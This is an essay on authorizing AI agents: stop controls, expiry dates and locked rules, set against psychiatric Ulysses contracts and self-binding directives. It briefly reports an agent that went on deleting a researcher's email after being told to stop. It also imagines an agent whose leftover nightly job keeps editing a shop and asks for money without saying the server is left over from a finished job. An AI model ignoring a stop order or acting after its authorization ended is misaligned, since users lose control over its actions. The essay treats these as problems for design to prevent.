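An authorization for an agent must include a way to stop the agent immediately. The user must be able to reach it from any device, and it must act on the software that carries out the agent's requests, because the agent may not obey an instruction to stop. The researcher whose agent was deleting her email told it to stop, and it kept deleting. The stop must also cover everything the agent has started, including other agents, scheduled jobs and queued messages.

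Stopping an agent immediately can do damage if it is halfway through moving a website. The software should start nothing new, and either complete the step in progress or restore the last working version, whichever it can do without further decisions by the agent. The user also shouldn't lose finished work by stopping. When a session ends, Cowork saves the files it has delivered but not working files it hasn't handed over, so a person who stops early may lose something. Research ethics forbids penalizing participants for withdrawing, and this loss is a mild version of such a penalty.

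She also needs one list of every permission in force across all sessions, projects, websites and devices. Each entry should give the permission's task, what it allows, when she granted it and when it ends. The agent's company can't list what it doesn't control, such as a password the user typed into a message months ago. So the restricted login and the limited card need their own expiry dates, which the web host and the bank will enforce even if the agent's settings fail.

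The authorization should end when the task does, or on a fixed date if that comes first. The date is needed because a purpose like "keep the shop running" has no natural end, and an agent that decides whether its own work is finished can always find more to do. For a short task, the date might be the next Monday. For a recurring one, such as a monthly sales summary, three months seems reasonable, because by then the user has seen a few summaries and can tell whether she still reads them.

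Automatic expiry can cause harm because people come to depend on what an agent does. If an agent makes a shop's only backups and its permission lapses without notice, the owner may not find out until she needs one. The system should therefore tell her a day or two beforehand what is about to stop. She can ignore the message if she doesn't mind, but to keep the agent working she has to choose a new end date, which takes more thought than clicking "renew". Her "never" rules should not expire with the rest, because a forgotten prohibition at worst makes the agent ask her, while a forgotten permission lets it do things she no longer wants.

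The list of the agent's actions she gets at the end should separate what she can still undo from what she can't, and include anything the agent has left behind, such as subscriptions, scheduled jobs and copies of files. The list can also create a privacy problem. Alexiou and colleagues point out that a permanent record of consent that nobody can alter may conflict with the European right to have personal data erased. A shop's log could avoid much of this problem by recording that the agent opened order 1,482 but leaving out the customer's address.

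Maya could put all of this in a few lines:

> This permission ends on Monday at 9 a.m., or as soon as I press stop. After that, don't start anything new, and cancel any scheduled jobs. Before it ends, tell me what will stop working. When it ends, send me a list of what you did, what I can still undo, and anything still running or costing me money. If I don't reply, do not continue. Anything I have ruled out stays ruled out after this permission ends.

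### Maya a month later

Suppose she had not written those lines. Her instructions said "until Monday", but the setting that let the agent act without asking had no end date. On Monday she thanked the agent and closed her laptop. The nightly check of the shop that the agent had set up kept running on the company's servers because nobody cancelled it.

Four weeks later, the larger server is still running at $15 a week, and the bill has reached the $60 Maya allowed. The agent asks for more money. Maya gets the request between customers at a craft fair and approves it because it looks like her usual hosting bill. That same week, she takes down the page for a lamp that has sold out. The nightly check treats the missing page as a fault and restores it. By morning, eleven people have paid for a lamp that is out of stock.

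Each of these actions fits a row of her table. She allowed up to $60 for server capacity, approved the extra money herself, and let the agent publish changes she could undo. But she gave those permissions for a job that ended on Monday, so her consent ended then too, even though the setting remained on. The company can show that it was never told to stop, which may matter when they argue about who pays, but not that she agreed to have her shop edited in a week when she believed nothing was editing it.

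The extra money is less clear. She agreed to it, and the web host was entitled to rely on her agreement. But she misunderstood what she was buying, and the agent could have prevented that by telling her the server was left over from a finished job.

The month also added risk for no benefit. If the nightly check took 20 actions, the agent took about 600 after the job was over. At the same illustrative 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm per action, the chance of at least one serious harm was 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰, or about 6%. She had accepted a risk of about 18% on her busiest weekend, but that was in return for a faster shop.

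Under the terms above, she would have received a message on Sunday that the nightly check was about to stop, and another on Monday that the server was costing $15 a week. She would probably have cancelled the server. If she wanted the check, she could have authorized a new one that only looks at the site and reports what it finds, with an end date after the holidays.

Now that she has found the eleven orders, she should first cancel the login with the web host and the card with the bank, which works even if the agent's own stop button doesn't. Then she should stop the agent, delete the scheduled check and take the page down again. She has to refund the customers herself, since withdrawing the authorization doesn't reverse their payments. Before she deletes the session, she should save a copy, because it may be the only record of why the page came back.

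## Authorizations meant to bind the person who gives them

Maya can press stop whenever she likes, but some psychiatric patients want an authorization that doctors will act on even while the patient is telling them to stop.

*Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) retells the story of Lucy, a patient described by the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy. Lucy is a professor of microbiology who has paranoid schizophrenia. Medication controls her illness with few side effects, but she sometimes decides that she has been well for so long that she no longer needs the drugs. She grows distrustful, then hears voices, then disappears and lives on the streets until the police arrest her. A hospital treats her, she goes back to work, and later it happens again. Because Lucy knows how her relapses begin, she might want to tell her doctors, while she is well, to treat her as soon as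 she becomes distrustful, even if she refuses at the time.

### Two kinds of psychiatric directive

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of what he called precommitment. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* explains that a person who expects to act against her own judgment in the future sets up a barrier now so that she doesn't have to rely on willpower. Psychiatrists and lawyers took up the idea under several names, including "psychiatric will" and "binding voluntary commitment", according to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*. Rebecca Dresser, who later argued with Dworkin about Margo, published a long legal analysis of these psychiatric contracts in 1982. Standing and Lawlor cite it for the objection that a patient may really have changed her mind.

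Most psychiatric advance directives aren't meant to bind the patient in this way. She writes down which drugs help her, which hospital she prefers and whom to call, and doctors consult the document if she becomes unable to decide. Like other advance directives, it generally doesn't bind her if she changes her mind while still competent, as *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on brain implants, points out.

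*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient who writes a self-binding directive agrees beforehand to compulsory admission or treatment, and can't revoke that agreement in the circumstances for which she wrote it. A member of the team that treats her also has to sign the directive.

Writers disagree about whether a patient must have lost capacity before anyone enforces a Ulysses contract. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* quotes two definitions. Claire Henderson and colleagues define the contract as a request for treatment during a future period of incapacity, whether or not the patient objects. Spellecy's definition also covers periods when the patient is merely unwilling to be treated. Enforcement is much easier to accept under Henderson's definition, because the patient can't decide for herself. Standing and Lawlor defend the harder case,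 in which she would still pass a legal test of competence.

### The case for enforcing the contract

Standing and Lawlor divide an illness like Lucy's into remission, spiralling and relapse. During spiralling, the warning signs have appeared but treatment might still prevent a relapse. The patient's mood, priorities and reasoning change, though often not enough for her to fail a competence test. Her doctors have to respect her refusal of treatment while she is competent, so a contract that applies only once she loses competence takes effect too late to help her.

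Their first argument is that competence comes in degrees. People become more competent guitarists with practice, and a threshold of competence has to be a point on some scale. A spiralling patient may therefore be above the threshold but less competent than when she signed the contract. Doctors could give more weight to her earlier decision, or require more competence than usual from someone who wants to overturn a carefully written contract.

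Greater competence is not enough by itself to justify following the earlier decision. Almost everyone is less competent after a bad night's sleep, and nobody thinks that yesterday's decision should therefore prevail. Lucy's case is different because she stands to lose her job, her home and her friends, and this has happened to her before. Standing and Lawlor's second argument is that doctors should prefer whichever decision better protects what she finds meaningful in her life. They accept that their arguments depend on one another.

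They also argue that enforcement restricts the patient only temporarily. If a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and nobody can shout a warning to him, a passer-by may hold him back, but only until it's clear that he knows about the damage. Similarly, doctors may treat a patient whose condition is worsening until she is stable, and then she can change or cancel the contract.

To test the view that all Ulysses contracts should be rejected, Standing and Lawlor imagine Ulysses alone on a self-steering ship, tied to a mast that only a controller on shore can unlock. The controller has promised not to unlock it until the ship has passed the Sirens. Ulysses might pass a competence test while he listens to them. He could agree that everyone who tried to reach the Sirens has died, and say he would gladly take the risk to be the first to succeed. On that view, the controller should release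 him, which seems wrong. Psychiatric cases differ, though, because the controller knows exactly where the Sirens are, while a psychiatrist has to judge from a patient's behavior when the danger has begun and when it has passed.

The last argument answers doctors who feel that forcing treatment on someone is worse than failing to help her. Standing and Lawlor agree that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but not always. A father who lets his baby starve, for example, is no better than one who smothers her. A doctor has a duty of care towards a patient who asked in writing for help at exactly this point, so refusing her is a kind of neglect. By their own account, this argument leads only to a stalemate between two wrongs, which the other arguments have to resolve.

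### Objections and safeguards

The oldest objection is about which self has authority. John Stuart Mill thought that the state should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. Standing and Lawlor agree, but reply that their contract never binds anyone permanently. They compare two ways an invented patient, Jack, might change his mind. In one, he makes an appointment and explains that he no longer wants doctors to treat him against his wishes. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says he has stopped taking his medication, and he tells the psychiatrist that he feels fine. Jack can cancel the contract by making an appointment, which a person whose illness is getting worse is unlikely to do.

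For doubtful cases, they borrow Spellecy's test, which asks whether the patient has rationally reconsidered her plan or only has a strong desire that conflicts with it. Her assessors are supposed to look at her reasoning and ignore its conclusion. It's doubtful that they can, because a psychiatrist who thinks refusing treatment is a mistake will probably find fault with her reasons for refusing.

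The second difficulty is that doctors may wrongly judge that a patient has lost capacity. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared findings from research with patients, relatives and professionals in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. They hold that doctors may not override a patient who still has capacity, and report that it can be hard to tell whether someone with early warning signs has lost it. Doctors can do more good by stepping in earlier, but they are also more likely to override a competent person. Standing and Lawlor would reduce the risk of error by accepting contracts only from people who have relapsed before, and only for treatments that have already worked for them. The contract would describe the patient's warning signs, and her own psychiatrist and a third person would both take part in the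 assessment.

A patient can be coerced when she writes the contract or when doctors enforce it. Relatives may press her to sign because her episodes exhaust them, so Standing and Lawlor want the idea to come from her, while she is well, and want a medical and legal body to approve the document. Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a neutral person, such as a support worker who has been a patient. Standing and Lawlor adapt a suggestion Dresser made about advance directives to prevent excessive force. The patient could state how much restraint she would accept, and doctors would have to abandon the contract if enforcing it would take more. The contract would also need a time limit on treatment and frequent review.

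These objections worry ethicists more than they worry the people who might use the directives. Scholten and colleagues found that potential users had few concerns about earlier and later selves. They feared pressure from relatives and professionals, and practical failures such as a directive that nobody can find when it is needed or a hospital with no free bed.

### What the law allows

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with rules for self-binding directives, which it has had since 2008. A patient must be at least 16, and an independent doctor must confirm that she has capacity. She writes the directive with the professional who treats her. It has to describe the circumstances in which doctors must treat her against her will, the treatment they must give, its maximum duration and the conditions for ending it earlier.

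Dutch judges can also authorize compulsory care for people without a self-binding directive. According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, they require a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm, and proof that compulsion is proportionate and a last resort. A self-binding directive is meant to let the patient set her own, earlier trigger. But Scholten and colleagues report that authorization to act on one follows a complex procedure that can take more than four weeks, which is far too long for a treatment meant to stop a relapse at its first signs. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study with Dutch patients and professionals, found that very few people complete a directive and that doctors rarely base compulsory care on one.

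In England and Wales, section 44 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) introduces "advance choice documents", in which a person who has capacity can record her decisions, wishes or feelings about admission to a psychiatric hospital and treatment there. Health authorities will have to arrange information and help for people who might want to write one, particularly in the year after a patient leaves hospital.

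These documents are not Ulysses contracts. By definition, they apply only when the person who wrote them lacks capacity on the matter in question, so they give nobody a reason to override a competent refusal. Doctors also don't have to follow them. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, explains that clinicians must "have regard" to the document and give a reason if they depart from it. Lucy could use hers to ask for early admission, and her doctors would have to consider the request.

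Section 44 is not yet in force. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* lists the few sections that took effect on February 18, 2026, and reports no timetable for the others. The government said in a ministerial answer of April 28, published in Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026), that it would hold a public consultation on the code of practice in early 2027.

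### What patients want, and what a trial found

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in October 2017. Respondents read a description of a "self-binding statement", in which a person says she wants her care plan respected even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness, and were asked whether this was a good idea. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 719 (77%) said definitely or probably yes, 120 were neutral and 90 said no.

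The researchers then analyzed the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Of these, 82% were in favor, and 89% of those in favor explained that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that they already give staff permission to detain them, and added, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 who were against, 26 said that what they think when unwell is still valid. One opponent enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway.

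Only about one in twenty people on the mailing list responded. Most were white, well-educated women, and people already interested in planning their care were probably more likely to reply. The question also began by saying that "some people think" such directives are a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Even if true support is well below 77%, the survey makes it hard to dismiss these directives as something professionals want to impose on patients.

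The survey gives less support to Standing and Lawlor's version. Gergel and colleagues observe that most respondents seemed to assume that doctors would act only after the patient had lost the capacity to decide. Respondents described a clear break between being well and being ill, whereas Standing and Lawlor describe a gradual decline in which doctors would step in early. Only 12 people raised a concern about how to establish that capacity was impaired. Either patients know from experience that the break is obvious, or the survey's short question didn't lead them to think about doubtful cases.

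Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, tested ordinary directives in a randomized trial in Lyon, Marseille and Paris. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had been hospitalized against their will within the previous year. Half were offered a form for recording their treatment preferences, warning signs and ways of coping, along with help from a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness whom the project had trained and employed. The others received usual care and were free to write a directive on their own.

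| Within 12 months | Offered a peer worker | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 196 | 198 |
| Completed a directive | 107 (54.6%) | 14 (7.1%) |
| Used it in a crisis | 29 (14.8%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| Had at least one compulsory admission | 53 (27.0%) | 79 (39.9%) |
| Had at least one psychiatric admission of any kind | 70 (35.7%) | 79 (39.9%) |

The fall in compulsory admissions is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The last two rows suggest how it happened. Similar numbers of people were admitted in both groups, but everyone admitted in the usual-care group had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 people in the other group went in only voluntarily.

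Only 29 people in the peer-worker group used their directive in a crisis, and doctors complied with 22 of those directives. That seems too few to explain the whole difference, so some of the benefit may have come from talking to a peer worker and thinking ahead. Participants and their psychiatrists also knew who was in which group, which may have affected admission decisions.

The trial didn't test Ulysses contracts, because none of these directives included an instruction to override a refusal. If anything, the trial weakens the case for such contracts, since people who plan for a crisis with someone they trust may agree to treatment during the crisis. Such planning would not help a patient like Lucy, whose illness makes her distrust everyone, and she is the kind of patient Standing and Lawlor had in mind.

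### The tired user

Someone who knows that late at night she will approve whatever her AI agent asks for may, like Ulysses, want to settle the matter beforehand, while she is alert. *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, a working paper by Michael Schrage of the MIT Sloan School of Management, opens with a chief financial officer who clears seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight. Schrage asks which version of the officer made those decisions, the one who set the company's priorities or the one who wanted the queue empty. He builds on the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 described self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves.

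She might conclude that she should switch on auto-approval, since her late-night approvals are worthless anyway. But the comparison with Ulysses doesn't support this.

Tiredness is not loss of capacity. At midnight Maya still understands what a backup is and what would happen without one, and could say so if asked. Some writers have proposed a similar use of Ulysses contracts for people who receive animal organs, so that they can't later refuse infection checks. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects this because such a contract makes sense only for someone who expects a period of impaired decision-making, which these patients don't. The idea that competence comes in degrees would not justify binding a tired user either. If a slight decline were enough, ordinary evening tiredness would prevent people from changing their plans.

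Ulysses's binding to the mast also covered one known danger and lasted only until the ship had passed an island. His sailors had a single order, to keep rowing and leave him tied up, and could not choose their own course. Auto-approval covers every kind of action the agent can take and often has no end date.

Most importantly, Ulysses had himself tied up, whereas auto-approval lets the agent act without asking and leaves the user as free as before. She can still raise the spending limit, delete a "never" rule or switch to unchecked auto-approval, so it doesn't protect her from her own late-night decisions. Reviewed auto-approval does replace her tired judgment with a program that doesn't get tired, but that is delegation rather than self-binding, and it is only as reliable as the program.

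Nobody should want an exact copy of a Ulysses contract, which would be an agent that keeps working when its user tells it to stop. Doctors may have to act against Lucy's objections because she could lose everything she has if they wait, but a user who stops an agent rarely loses more than time and some sales.

### Rules that nobody can lift on the spot

A rule that the user sets while alert and can't lift at the moment she wants to break it is a closer match to Ulysses tied to the mast. It is also easier to justify than a Ulysses contract, which requires people to use force on a patient who objects. The rule only stops a program from doing something the user can still do herself, so nobody has to decide whether she has lost capacity before enforcing it. Her later self loses only a convenience, and only for a few hours.

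In Yan's experiment, people often approved things they had earlier said the assistant should never do. A rule that can't be lifted would have stopped them, including any who had a good reason to change their minds.

Claude Code's auto mode has something similar: actions it is designed never to approve. Anthropic calls these "hard denies", and users can add their own. They bind a user less than the name suggests, because she can leave auto mode and make the decision herself, even if she wrote the rule to keep herself from deciding when tired. She can also run the command by hand, which is just as easy if the agent has written it out for her to paste.

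| Rule in Claude Code | How the user can get past it |
|---|---|
| Soft block in auto mode | Add an "allow" rule, which counts as an exception |
| Hard deny in auto mode | Leave auto mode, or run the command herself |
| Deny rule in managed settings | Not through the agent, unless she controls those settings |

An organization's administrator controls its managed settings. A deny rule there blocks an action before it reaches the classifier, and Anthropic says nothing can override it. The administrator can also use these settings to switch off auto mode and bypassPermissions for everyone in the organization. But this lets a company bind its employees, which rests on the employer's authority over its own systems and doesn't require a theory of how an earlier self can bind a later one. A person who works alone is her own administrator and can later undo any restriction she sets.

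Schrage proposes a gentler arrangement. In his example, a company has told an agent to flag any supplier renewal that raises the price by more than 5%. At 11 p.m. the officer who made that rule tells the agent to process one anyway. The agent records the conflict and presents it for a decision, without obeying or refusing the new instruction. This is useful if someone else makes the decision or if it can wait until morning, but if the same officer makes it at 11:01, the agent has only added one more prompt.

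The psychiatric safeguards suggest better terms. Jack can cancel his contract by making an appointment but not while a doctor is standing over him. Similarly, a user should be able to change a locked rule, but not while she is asking the agent to break it. The lock should cover a few named actions, expire automatically, and include exceptions she has considered beforehand, as in Dresser's clause. Making the rules stricter or stopping the agent should take effect immediately, while loosening the rules should take a day.

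### The night before the launch

In the spring, Maya is launching a new range of lamps. It goes on sale on a Friday at 9 a.m., and she expects to be up late on Thursday with the agent still working. She knows she may loosen her rules late at night, because she originally switched on auto-approval to get rid of the prompts at bedtime. So on Tuesday afternoon she decides which rules she should not be able to loosen on Thursday night.

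She picks the ban on deleting backups, the ban on writing to customers as a group, and the spending limit. She leaves out the rule about changing prices, because she may well need to correct one at the last minute and can correct it again if she gets it wrong. Then she writes:

> From 6 p.m. on Thursday until noon on Friday, I can't loosen the rules on backups, group messages or spending. If I try, tell me which rule it is and when I can change it, and carry on with what is allowed. I can still add rules, and I can stop you at any time. The one exception is that if the shop has charged people the wrong amount, you may write to those customers once my brother and I have both approved the message.

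The agent may follow her latest message instead, so she still relies on the card limit and the restricted hosting login. But her own login can delete backups, and she might give it to the agent at midnight. She could ask her brother to change that login's password on Thursday afternoon and keep the new one to himself until Friday, which would make him the controller on shore.

Giving Maya's brother the password has the same drawback as giving a relative power over a patient's treatment. If they quarrel, or if he has lent her money and has his own views on how she runs the shop, he could keep the password after noon on Friday. A web host or an agent company could offer her a lock with a timer, which would serve her better because it would open at noon regardless of what anyone wants. Until one does, she can leave the password in a sealed envelope at her brother's house, where neither of them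 can use it without the other finding out.

At 11:40 on Thursday night the shop is slow, and the agent reports that the server's disk is nearly full. Maya tells it to delete the old backups. It replies that she has locked the rule against deleting them until noon, and offers to compress the photographs of last year's lamps instead, which would free about half as much space. The shop is still a little slow when the sale opens, and she probably loses a few customers. If she decides afterwards that the rule was too strict, she can drop it the following Tuesday.
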